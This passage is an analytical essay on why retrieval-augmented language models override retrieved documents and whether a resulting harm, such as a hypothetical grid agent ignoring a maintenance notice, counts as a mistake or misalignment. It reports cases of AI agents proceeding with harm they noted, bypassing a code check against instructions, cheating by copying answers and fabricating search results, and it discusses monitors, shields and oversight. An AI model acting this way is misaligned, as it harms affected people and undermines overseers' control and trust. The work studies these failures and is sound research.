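In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train models to rely only on the retrieved documents. They replaced the answers in Natural Questions passages, rewarded a model for giving the replacement, and penalised it for giving the original answer or neither answer. They also penalised it for repeating itself or drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

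Llama-2-7b-chat's memorisation ratio fell from 40.0% to 0.7%, and the share of its answers containing the swapped name rose from 46% to 95%. Ordinary training on example answers worked almost as well, with a ratio of 1.2%, but made the model reply in bare phrases instead of sentences.

The new behaviour carried over unevenly to other tasks. On StrategyQA questions with a contradicting passage, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 67% to 77% for Vicuna-7b but fell from 74% to 65% for Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-2-7b-chat's score on a school maths test also fell, from 21.7% to 17.1%.

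Zhang and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it answers from the document rather than from memory. A model that repeats a false document is trustworthy by that definition, and their training penalised true answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has a similar aim. Part of the reward comes from asking a model whether the context supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems right.

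Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful to the documents it is given. In *GRACE* (2026), this training made Qwen3-1.7B more accurate but lowered its score for reasoning faithfully from the context from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step raised both. If a power-grid agent answers correctly without reading a notice about a line's status, it may just have been lucky, and it could fail the next time the status changes.

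### Comparing the methods

Researchers usually test a new method on the problem they designed it to solve, but *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on the same tests, using up to 11 models for each. The methods included fine-tuning, better prompts, two relatives of context-aware decoding, and Jin and colleagues' removal of memory heads or context heads. In another, separate copies of a model checked whether the passage was relevant and whether the answer followed it. The comparison didn't include ParamMute, CK-PLUG or reinforcement learning.

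The questions came from CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, with passages that supported the right answer, contradicted the model or were irrelevant. A model scored a point if it gave the answer that a relevant passage supported, or if it kept its own answer when the passage was irrelevant.

No method was best overall. On Natural Questions and DRUID, every method's average gain over an unmodified model was close to zero across all passage types. Removing memory heads helped with conflicting passages but hurt with irrelevant ones. Adaptive contrastive decoding, which is designed to resist irrelevant text, did the opposite. The prompting methods were the most stable and required among the least computation.

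The best combinations of model and method on Natural Questions show the same trade-off between relevant and irrelevant passages. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 74% on relevant passages and 46% on irrelevant ones. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version, with separate copies checking the answer, scored 59% and 73%. On DRUID, one combination did well on both, at 74% and 94%, but only about 17 of the test passages (0.4%) were irrelevant.

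With fine-tuning, improved prompts or the removal of memory heads, models scored almost perfectly on conflicting sentences from CounterFact, the simplest dataset. The same methods brought no comparable gains on Natural Questions or DRUID. This difference is a reason to discount the large gains that other studies report on passages with swapped names.

### Heeding true warnings without accepting false ones

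*CUB* tests whether a model can distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but not true passages from false ones. In its conflicting passages for Natural Questions, the correct answer is swapped for a false one, and a model scores a point only by repeating the false answer.

Suppose someone plants a false notice about line 12, worded like a real one, and the model's logits are the same as before. Context-aware decoding at α = 0.5 again produces "no", and the agent takes a working line out of service. Setting α below 0.2 would prevent that, but the agent would then override the real notice too. No value of α makes the agent accept the real notice and reject the false one, because the formula doesn't depend on which is true. Switching off feed-forward layers and rewarding a model for repeating whatever is in its document have the same limitation.

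Stronger reliance on documents is still worthwhile if nearly all the documents that contradict the model are true and following a false one does little harm. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues for an adjustable setting because the quality of documents varies. A developer could, for example, make the grid agent rely heavily on the operator's own log and much less on web pages. The developer would then be the one deciding which source to trust.

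Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, tried to train that judgement into the model. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards an answer for being correct, whichever source it came from. For each training question, the model writes some answers without the passages and some with them. The method then scores both groups as possible responses to the prompt that includes the passages:

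$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

*R* is the reward for an answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover both groups. If the passages are false and the model's memory is right, the answers from memory score above average, and training makes the model more likely to give them even when it is given the passages. If the passages are right and memory is wrong, the answers based on the passages score higher. Lin and colleagues also reduce the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't stop using memory early in training.

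They trained on an equal mix of correct and incorrect passages and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary version used the same reward but trained only on answers the model wrote with the passages. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on multi-step questions.

| Method | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% |
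| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 gained 17 points on false passages and lost 2.5 on true ones, a much better trade-off than a fixed setting could allow. The abstract's claim of no loss with accurate passages is true only for some question sets. Its headline gain of 22.89% is an average over questions that the model could already answer from memory but that were paired with false passages.

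In the line 12 example, the model should do the reverse and drop a wrong memory in favor of a true document. Knowledgeable-R1 did this 69.1% of the time in one part of the test, compared with 72.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In another part it did slightly better, with 73.1% against 72.0%. Learning to resist false passages therefore didn't make the model much more likely to keep its own errors.

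It is less clear what determines which source the model relies on. It may have learned when its memory is reliable, or only how to recognise the style of the invented passages, which would not help against a well-written fake. Memory is also useful only for checking facts that training covered. A model that has learned the capital of France can reject a passage that names Lyon, but nothing in its weights can show whether line 12 is under maintenance today. It would have to judge the notice by its source, its date and the operator's other records.

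## Whether an overridden document makes the harm a mistake or misalignment

Google DeepMind's definitions are worded to cover knowledge broadly, which makes the line 12 outage look more like misalignment, but the accompanying examples and remedies fit a mistake better. The answer depends mainly on why the agent loaded the line, which can't be determined just from the notice being in the context window.

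### Google DeepMind's definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The plan covers only harm large enough to affect humanity, but its definitions apply to harm of any size. The paper divides harm into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, when no single one of them is at fault. The other two areas are misalignment and mistakes.

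Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a technical meaning, under which a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations, even if the model can't put it into words.

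This is much broader than the everyday meaning of knowing something. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that misalignment includes cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias or has been trained to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. Elsewhere, they compare this kind of knowledge to a person's unconscious biases.

An *extrinsic reason* lies in the surroundings. In their example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and the system was not told. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on context the system never had.

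A mistake is a harmful output from a system that did not know the output would have consequences its developer did not intend, with "know" defined in the same way. To distinguish mistakes from the other areas, the definition also requires that the harm follow from a short sequence of outputs and that the user neither asked for it nor intended it.

The paper's examples show how Shah and colleagues apply these definitions:

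| Example | Reason for the harm | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Joke at a funeral | Nobody told the system where the user was | Mistake |
| Overloaded power line | The system may not know that the line needs maintenance | Mistake |
| Advice to put glue on pizza | The system takes sarcastic text as serious advice | Mistake |
| New chemical compound | The compound turns out to have destructive properties | Generally a mistake |
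| Biased loan decisions | Part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status | Misalignment |
| Flattering feedback | Part of the model infers the user's opinion and adjusts its evaluation to match | Misalignment |

The power line example is the same as the line 12 case, but without the notice. If the notice is in the agent's context window, the paper's stated reason for calling the outage a mistake no longer applies. That doesn't show the outage is misalignment, and the paper doesn't discuss the case with a notice.

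Shah and colleagues write that a single incident can fall into more than one area, or into none, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replaced these definitions. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, covers misalignment by assessing whether a model is capable enough to get around basic oversight, but gives no test for whether a model knew it was causing harm. It refers to the 2025 paper for possible safeguards.

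### The argument for misalignment

Applied to line 12, the definitions suggest this argument:

1. Harm that an AI system causes for intrinsic reasons its designers would not endorse is misalignment.
2. A factor that a probe could read from the model's activations counts as something the system knew.
3. The notice was in the context window, and a probe could have read it from the activations.
4. The designers want the agent to heed notices like this one.

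Therefore, the outage was misalignment.

The first two premises come from Shah and colleagues. The other two and the conclusion apply their definitions to a system overriding a document, a kind of case that none of their paper's examples covers. Each of the last three premises has a problem, and so does the step from the premises to the conclusion.

### Whether the notice was in the system

An intrinsic reason must be present in the AI system or its training process. The operator wrote the notice after training ended, so it was in the model's input rather than its training data or weights. One could argue that an input is part of the system's surroundings, like the funeral.

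The paper's examples suggest the opposite, that the notice can count as something in the system once the model has read it. The joke is a mistake because the system "was not told" about the funeral, which implies that telling it would have made a difference. In the flattery example, the user's opinion also arrives in the prompt, yet Shah and colleagues still treat the model's response to it as an intrinsic reason. They also write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs", which suggests taking the input as given and assessing what the model did with it.

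The probe criterion makes it too easy to count a document's contents as known. A transformer first uses a fixed table to convert each token into a list of numbers. Before the first layer runs, a program could use the same table to turn those numbers back into the words of the notice. If researchers may probe any layer at any position, everything in the context window counts as known, including passages that had no effect on the model.

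The words "in principle" also set no limit on how powerful the probe can be. A large neural network used as a probe could read "line 12 is under maintenance", infer that loading the line would cause an outage, and report that the grid agent knew this, even though the probe had made the inference.

A more useful criterion would limit the probe to a simple classifier and apply it late in the network, at the position where the model chooses its action. Karim and colleagues found that some models encode the right answer there but still give a wrong one, though their tests used arbitrary word pairs. The third premise could be true of line 12 under this criterion, but an operator would have to run the test to find out. Shah and colleagues don't specify these limits, so this criterion is stricter than theirs.

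### Whether knowing the notice means knowing the harm

Harm counts as a mistake only if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harmful consequences its developer did not intend. The agent could know what the notice says without knowing this. It would also have to connect the notice with the command it was about to give, foresee the outage, and recognise that the developer would not want one.

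To show that the agent knew about the harm, researchers would need a probe that finds something closer to "this command will cause an outage" at the moment the agent gave the command. Finding "line 12, no load" would not be enough.

The chemistry example supports distinguishing the two. A system that designs a new compound presumably knows the compound's structure, from which its destructive properties follow. Shah and colleagues still say that such cases would generally be mistakes, because the system did not know what the compound would do. Knowing a fact from which the harm follows is evidently not enough to make the harm misalignment.

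Inferring an outage from a maintenance notice takes far fewer steps than inferring a molecule's effects, and most current models could probably do it if asked. But a model that can draw a conclusion when asked may not draw it while working on something else. In *SEAM*, one model saw all the relevant pages together and said that certain harmful tasks should stop. When working as an agent, it carried out nearly half of those tasks.

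The premise is much stronger when the agent writes the harm down. One of the *SEAM* agents wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then booked it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a similar case from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. During a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway, then decided to continue. METR called this a misalignment incident.

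If the grid agent had written that the notice forbids loading line 12 but that there was no other way to meet demand, its reasoning would look much the same. An agent that never mentions the notice gives no such evidence.

### What made the agent load the line

The larger problem is the step from the premises to the conclusion. The paper defines an intrinsic reason as the reason *for* the harmful output. In the loan example, the applicant's protected status changes the decision, and in the flattery example, the user's opinion changes the feedback. A probe that detects either of these has found something that drove the output.

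Reading the notice from the activations would show that the agent had information that should have stopped it from producing the output, but would not explain why it went ahead.

Suppose one copy of the grid agent retrieves the notice and another does not, but the notice has no effect on the first copy. Both then load line 12 through the same computation. Under the original argument, the first copy would be misaligned and the second mistaken, only because the first had retrieved the notice.

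Both copies tend to act on what training taught them about line 12 even when a document says otherwise. This tendency makes no difference to the second copy, which has no document to override, but it explains the outage in the first. It also fits the definition of an intrinsic reason, since it lies in the weights and comes from training, and the designers would not endorse it. It resembles the "instinctive" bias in the footnote.

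This gives a better argument for misalignment:

1. Harm that an AI system causes for intrinsic reasons its designers would not endorse is misalignment.
2. The agent loaded line 12 because training had left it with a bias towards its own memory over retrieved notices.
3. That bias is an intrinsic reason, and the designers would not endorse it.

Again, only the first premise is in the paper. This version has the advantage of not requiring the agent to have known what the notice meant. Training can also produce such a bias. Goyal and colleagues found that their models learned to rely on memory when trained on examples whose documents added little.

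This might happen through what the paper calls *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. If the documents in training nearly always agree with the model's memory, a model that answers from memory and one that answers from the document will give the same answers and get the same rewards. Their answers differ only when the document and memory conflict, as they do over line 12.

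But the second premise is a claim about cause, and it could be false. If the network compared the notice with memory and gave memory too much weight, as in the earlier example with logits, that would be a bias in the ordinary sense. If it never connected the notice with the decision, the agent answered from memory because nothing else was available to it. We can't tell which happened from the outage alone.

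### Retrieved text that designers want ignored

The argument also assumes that the designers want the agent to heed the notice. This is easy to accept for line 12, because an operator who connects an agent to its maintenance records presumably wants the agent to use them. This inference relies on the system's purpose, since Shah and colleagues give no general rule about how a model should treat retrieved text.

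Models should ignore some retrieved text, and developers train them to do so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Someone had inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the model's web search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception, but closer investigation showed that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to hijack a model. Its training had included such attacks and taught it to ignore them.

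A maintenance notice can contain both a fact, "line 12 is under maintenance", and an instruction, "line 12 must carry no load". Because the instruction comes from a document instead of the user, a model trained to disregard instructions in retrieved text might disregard it. The designers would want the model to disregard such instructions in general, but not this one.

The paper's definition of misalignment refers to "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse", which can be read two ways. If the test is whether designers would endorse the habit in general, the outage is not misalignment, because they built the habit in deliberately. If the test is whether they would endorse how the habit operated in this case, the outage is misalignment.

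### The argument for a mistake

Either argument for misalignment could leave almost nothing that counts as a mistake. If a system knows everything a probe could read, it can make mistakes only about facts it was never given. If any unwanted tendency in the weights counts as an intrinsic reason, even those mistakes may count as misalignment. In the paper's power line example, the agent receives no notice, but it acts on a belief about the line that presumably came from training and is now wrong. The designers would not endorse that belief either.

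Shah and colleagues limit the second problem by calling a reason extrinsic when the harm depends crucially on context the system was not given. Under this definition, the original power line example and the funeral joke still count as mistakes. It doesn't help with line 12, because the agent had the notice.

The pizza example is the best evidence that Shah and colleagues would call the line 12 outage a mistake. They describe the system that recommended putting glue on pizza as taking sarcastic content for serious advice, which implies that it had been given the sarcastic text. If being given the relevant text were enough to make a system know that its answer was harmful, the pizza advice would have to be misalignment, but they present it as a typical present-day mistake.

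The comparison isn't perfect. The text the pizza system retrieved may have lacked some clues to the sarcasm, such as what kind of website it came from. The pizza system also followed a document it should have rejected, while the grid agent made the opposite error, so training both to rely more on their documents would improve the grid agent and make the pizza system worse. Still, both systems had text that was relevant to the answer and misjudged it.

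The paper attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. Its other examples mostly involve missing information. For instance, medical staff often pass on key facts by word of mouth, so a system that sees only the digital records may make bad decisions. The grid agent had the information, so the outage it caused is a mistake only if the agent lacked a capability.

The *SEAM* agent often overlooked safety limits on its screen, but it did even worse with ordinary limits. This is some evidence of a general weakness rather than a particular disregard for safety.

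Models that override a document can often follow it when the prompt tells them to. All five models in Jeripity Venkata's tests followed a false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. A model that can do this when asked doesn't simply lack the capability, but it may lack the judgement to tell, without being asked, which source deserves trust. Sun and colleagues found that even explicit instructions about which source to use don't always work, so this judgement seems to be a weakness.

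Separating a bias from an inability is a reasonable way to save the paper's distinction. If the network inferred that the line must carry no load, but a trained bias toward memory outweighed that conclusion, the harm has an intrinsic reason much like the one in the loan example. If the network failed to infer it, the harm is closer to the pizza advice. This reading goes beyond the paper, but it makes sense of both examples. Whether to call the harm a mistake or misalignment then depends on an experiment that researchers have not done on a case like line 12.

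### Narrower and broader definitions

Other writers define misalignment differently, and several would classify the outage without asking what a probe could read.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. It calls the other area "accidents". An agent that is trying to deliver power safely but misjudges a notice has the right goal, so an outage it caused would be an accident.

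*On Google's Safety Plan*, a commentary on the paper, calls the four areas a taxonomy of fault, in which misalignment is bad behaviour on purpose and a mistake is bad behaviour by accident. This leaves out instinctive bias, which the paper's definition of misalignment covers even though it isn't on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Shah and colleagues but also narrows the idea, to cases where the system knew that an action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway. By both accounts, an agent that never registered the notice made a mistake, while one that wrote the hazard down and went ahead is a much better candidate for misalignment.

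Most cases where a model overrides a retrieved document would also not count as misalignment under the definitions in *The Shadow Self* (2026). The paper classes failures that come from limited capacity as malfunctions, and reserves misalignment for failures that stem from an agent's preferences, patterns of value or hidden objectives. A bias towards remembered facts is hard to classify because it is internal to the model but not obviously a value.

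Broader definitions drop the condition about knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a system is misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. An agent that regularly overrode maintenance notices would have such a propensity regardless of what it knew, though a single outage would not be enough to show it.

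*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) classifies a robot as misaligned if it crushes a bag of chips while trying to pick it up, even if its plan was fine. The paper also has a category for systems whose actions contradict their stated reasoning. A grid agent that wrote "line 12 is under maintenance" and then loaded the line would fit this category, regardless of whether the statement or the action reflected its actual knowledge.

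Großmann warns that the broadest uses of "misalignment" can make it a catch-all for failure, because people who infer it from a harmful outcome can call almost any accident misalignment afterwards. He compares this to judging with hindsight, which negligence law tries to avoid by asking what was knowable at the time. The harm in the line 12 case was more clearly knowable than in most, because the notice was in the agent's input before it acted. But a person can be negligent by failing to take in a document on their desk, which is different from knowingly causing harm. The paper's two areas have no separate category for harm that a system should have foreseen and didn't.

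### Finding out why the agent did it

Both Großmann and *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argue that a harmful result or a worrying action can't establish misalignment on its own, since an accident or confusion can lead to either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers found an innocent explanation for behaviour that had looked sinister. The post argues for follow-up investigations, which it calls model forensics, into why a model acted as it did. These can show that the behaviour had an innocent explanation or add to the evidence that the model is misaligned.

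One of its investigations shows how this might work for the grid agent. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, and the check blocked the model from saving until it fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

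The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding the work or had misunderstood the task. It bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is consistent with avoiding work. When they described the situation in the third person and asked what should be done, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task.

The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew its developer would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that was hiding something should have chosen a narrow review more often after going around the check, but this one did not. They concluded that the model was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the review test could have missed misalignment, for example if the model had realised it was being tested.

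An operator could test the grid agent in similar ways. They could show a fresh copy of the model the notice and the planned command, and see whether it advises against loading the line. They could also check when the agent overrides the notice. If it does so more often when demand is hard to meet without line 12, it may be putting its target ahead of the notice. If the rate instead depends on how strongly the old capacity figure appears in the training data, a bias towards memory is more likely. It would be a worse sign if the agent hid the notice from the operator in its report, though agents can give false reports for innocent reasons. For example, the *SEAM* agent that ordered a flammable ointment and then said it had stopped had lost access to its own earlier reasoning.

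Another case in the post suggests a simple test. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at a task by copying the answers it was supposed to help another model work out. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which they took as a sign that the cheating came from poor judgement. The grid agent could similarly be made to write down, before each command, whether any notice applied. If it then stopped overriding notices, that would suggest a lapse of attention, and the written check would also be an easy fix.

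These methods assume that a model has a single, coherent reason for what it does. The post acknowledges that this may be wrong, because one circuit in a network could drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. Such an agent might encode "loading line 12 is dangerous" and still load it for an unrelated reason. There is no obvious answer to whether the agent "knew", even for someone who could see all of its activations.

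### Which remedy fits

Shah and colleagues defined the four areas by grouping harms that have similar remedies, so one can also classify the outage by what would have prevented it. They see the main source of risk in misalignment as an adversary, the AI system itself, and in mistakes as the complexity of the real world. Applying this idea to the remedies for line 12 favours calling the outage a mistake, though not on every point.

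For mistakes, the paper recommends making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and using shields. A shield is a separate system that checks whether an action is safe before it takes effect. One data centre cooling system used a shield, among other measures, to stay within safe operating limits.

Line 12 is well suited to a shield. An ordinary program could compare every command with the maintenance log and block any that would load a listed line. This check would not depend on why the agent gave the command, but it would depend on the log being accurate.

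A simple block of this kind works only if the agent isn't trying to get around it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the same point about an AI system that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the system was confused, a filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way past the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive defences. Nothing in the line 12 case suggests the agent would try to evade the shield.

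Making the agent more capable is less certain to help. Reasoning before acting reduced harm in *SEAM*, and larger models use documents better on average in some tests. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models also kept their own answers more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. A more capable grid agent might likewise have a stronger memory of line 12's capacity and override the document more often.

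Informed oversight, one of the paper's remedies for misalignment, would also have worked. It requires the overseer to know everything the AI system knew when it produced an output, and to approve the output only if it is acceptable. This is very hard when the relevant knowledge is hidden in a network, but it is easy for line 12 because the notice is plain text in the context window. An overseer who saw the notice next to the planned command would refuse the command. A second language model could do the checking, but it might have learned the same outdated fact and override the notice too.

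Correcting a trained bias is also partly a misalignment problem, since the paper's plan for addressing misalignment includes working out which situations training needs to cover. Conflicts between documents and memory would be an obvious addition. Measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider would help less. Limiting the agent's access to the grid would reduce the damage, but monitoring it for deception would not catch an agent that wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

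Shah and colleagues recommend using the remedies for each area when an incident falls into several. An operator could therefore install the shield and retrain the agent without deciding whether the outage was a mistake or misalignment. The distinction matters more for research priorities, because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle mistakes and consider severe harm from them much less likely.

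That expectation depends on testing. Before giving the agent control of the grid, an operator could run it in a simulation with hundreds of notices that contradict its training. If the notices were realistic, an agent that simply favoured its memory or used documents badly should fail there about as often as in real use. But an agent that knew the notices were right and had some reason to ignore them could behave well until the test was over.

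## Other tests of whether a system knew what it was shown

Philosophers, AI researchers and courts also use tests other than probes to decide what an AI system knew. These tests are based on how the system acts, how consistently it answers, what it states, or which records it relies on. In the line 12 case, they often give different results from the probe criterion and from each other.

To compare them, consider four versions of the outage. The notice is genuine in all of them, and the agent always loads the line.

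- **Never retrieved.** The notice is in the document store, but the agent's search misses it.
- **Encoded but not mentioned.** The notice is in the context window, and a probe can read "line 12, no load" from the activations. The agent never mentions it.
- **Acknowledged and overridden.** The agent writes that line 12 must carry no load, then loads it.
- **Dismissed as fake.** The agent reads the notice, writes that it is probably fake, and loads the line.

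### Acting as if the notice were true

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that Ward and colleagues (2023), in their work on AI deception, define a system as believing a fact if it acts as it would if it had observed that fact. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar definition that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

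If the grid agent wants to deliver power safely, loading a line under maintenance doesn't serve that goal. By this test, the agent doesn't seem to have believed the notice in any of the four versions.

If having the notice in the context window counts as observing the fact, though, an agent that ignores every notice passes the test, because it acts the same after retrieving the notice as it does when it observes the fact. The test therefore has to present the fact in a way that changes what the agent does. A sentence from the user might work, since the agents in *SEAM* heeded warnings from the user far more often than warnings in an email. If the agent leaves line 12 alone when the user mentions the maintenance but loads it after retrieving the notice, then retrieving the notice didn't make it believe the line was out of service.

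A more serious objection is that actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. The agent might load the line even though it believes the notice, because it cares more about meeting demand, so a single command isn't enough to show that it disbelieved the notice.

The reply is to look at more of what the agent does. If it loads line 12 but also arranges backup power in case the line fails, it is acting as if the notice were true and the risk were worth taking. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers then used some of a model's answers to infer one number,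 *z*, for its degree of belief, and used *z* to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they used

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*z*) is ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), and *a_j* = 1 means that the model takes the action. Together, α and β set how strong the belief must be before the model is more likely than not to act, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point.

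For the most capable models, this one number ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, but weaker models were much less predictable.

The formula shows how an agent could acknowledge the notice and still load the line. Suppose its degree of belief that line 12 is out of service is 0.6, and β is 4 for every decision. If its threshold is 0.5 for saying that the line is out of service and 0.8 for leaving it unloaded, it will say so 84% of the time but leave the line unloaded only 2% of the time. Both the statement and the action follow from the same belief. An engineer might call the 0.8 threshold reckless, but that would be a fault in how the agent weighs the risk, not in its belief.

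None of the three settings included a retrieved document that conflicted with a model's memory, so it is still unclear whether one number would predict behaviour as well in a case like line 12.

### Answering consistently

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers fit together. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. By the definition of knowledge as true belief, a model knows a fact if the fact is true and the model meets three conditions:

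1. It has high confidence in the fact compared with the alternatives.
2. It also believes everything that follows from the fact.
3. It believes nothing that contradicts the fact.

Brink and colleagues use a looser version, in which a model knows a fact if it reproduces it consistently.

Researchers could test the grid agent by giving copies of it the same context and asking whether line 12 is in service, how much load it can carry, and which lines are available tonight. One question would not be enough, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording alone can change a model's answer.

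An agent that never retrieved the notice would fail because it would consistently give a false answer. One that dismissed the notice as fake would also fail because it has little confidence in what the notice says. If the agent encoded the notice but didn't mention it, the result depends on how it answers these questions, which we can't predict from the outage alone.

The agent that acknowledged the notice is harder to judge, because it might answer every question correctly and still load the line. It passes if only its answers count, but fails if the command to load the line also counts as a sign that it believed the line could carry power, since that belief contradicts its answers.

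The three conditions are also very strict. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By the strict definition, it therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals, even though it had answered that they are.

One reply is to use a looser test, which checks only the consequences that matter for the task and allows some exceptions. Fierro and colleagues derive such a definition of knowledge from the philosopher J. L. Austin, and by that definition Llama did know the fact. An agent that can repeat the notice but still includes line 12 among tonight's available lines would fail even this looser test.

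Neither definition has general support. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 49% disagreed with the true-belief definition, while 52% of the computer scientists agreed with it. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said no. Many philosophers would therefore reject the question about line 12 before applying any of these tests.

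### Stating the fact

Under the simplest test, a system knows any fact it states. Fierro and colleagues mention this as an extreme reading of one of their five definitions of knowledge, but they recommend against it because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief.

The test is still useful for line 12, where everyone agrees that the notice was true. The agent that wrote "line 12 must carry no load" passes, and those that never retrieved or never mentioned the notice fail. The agent that dismissed the notice also fails, because it reported the notice's claim without asserting that the claim was true.

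A system can state something it doesn't believe, so its statements are good evidence of its beliefs only if it is honest. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that makes only statements it believes. A model might also copy a sentence from its context without using that sentence in the rest of its computation.

Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models stated were fairly good measures of the belief inferred from their answers as a whole, especially in the most capable models. This supports trusting such statements in general, but it can't show that a particular one was sincere. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers, whereas an agent that has just caused an outage might.

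### Relying on a notebook

The tests so far treat the document store as something outside the agent. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that external records can be part of what someone believes. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up its address on 53rd Street, and goes there. They argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes an address before recalling it.

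They list four features that make this a clear case of belief:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers say the first three are crucial and the fourth is open to argument. They do not treat the four as a strict checklist, and they accept that some cases will have no definite answer.

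A RAG store can work much like Otto's notebook. Suppose the agent searches the operator's records before nearly every command, usually finds the right notices, and normally acts on them. A single failed search is like Otto being unable to read his notebook in the dark, and Clark and Chalmers say that such an occasional interruption doesn't end a belief. By this test, the agent and its store together may have believed the notice that the agent never retrieved. But if its searches often miss maintenance notices, the information wasn't easily available and the agent fails the test.

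The other three versions fail instead because the agent was shown the information but didn't endorse it. One lapse might not end a standing belief, but an agent that regularly favours its own memory doesn't automatically endorse what it retrieves.

This test might credit people and machines with far too many beliefs, so that someone with a phone counts as believing the whole Internet. Clark and Chalmers reply that the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions for most people, and that they would be much less likely to credit someone with a lasting belief from a guidebook consulted only once.

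That reply works less well for a store with many authors. The operator's records might contain both the notice and the old capacity sheet. The agent would normally endorse either one, but it can't sensibly believe both that line 12 is available tonight and that it isn't. Otto's notebook is less likely to have this problem because he approved each entry himself. This is a reason to keep the fourth condition when applying the test to a RAG system.

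### What the law counts as knowing

Courts have long had to decide what people knew, and they use categories between knowing and not knowing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court distinguished several of them:

- **Actual knowledge.** The person knew the fact.
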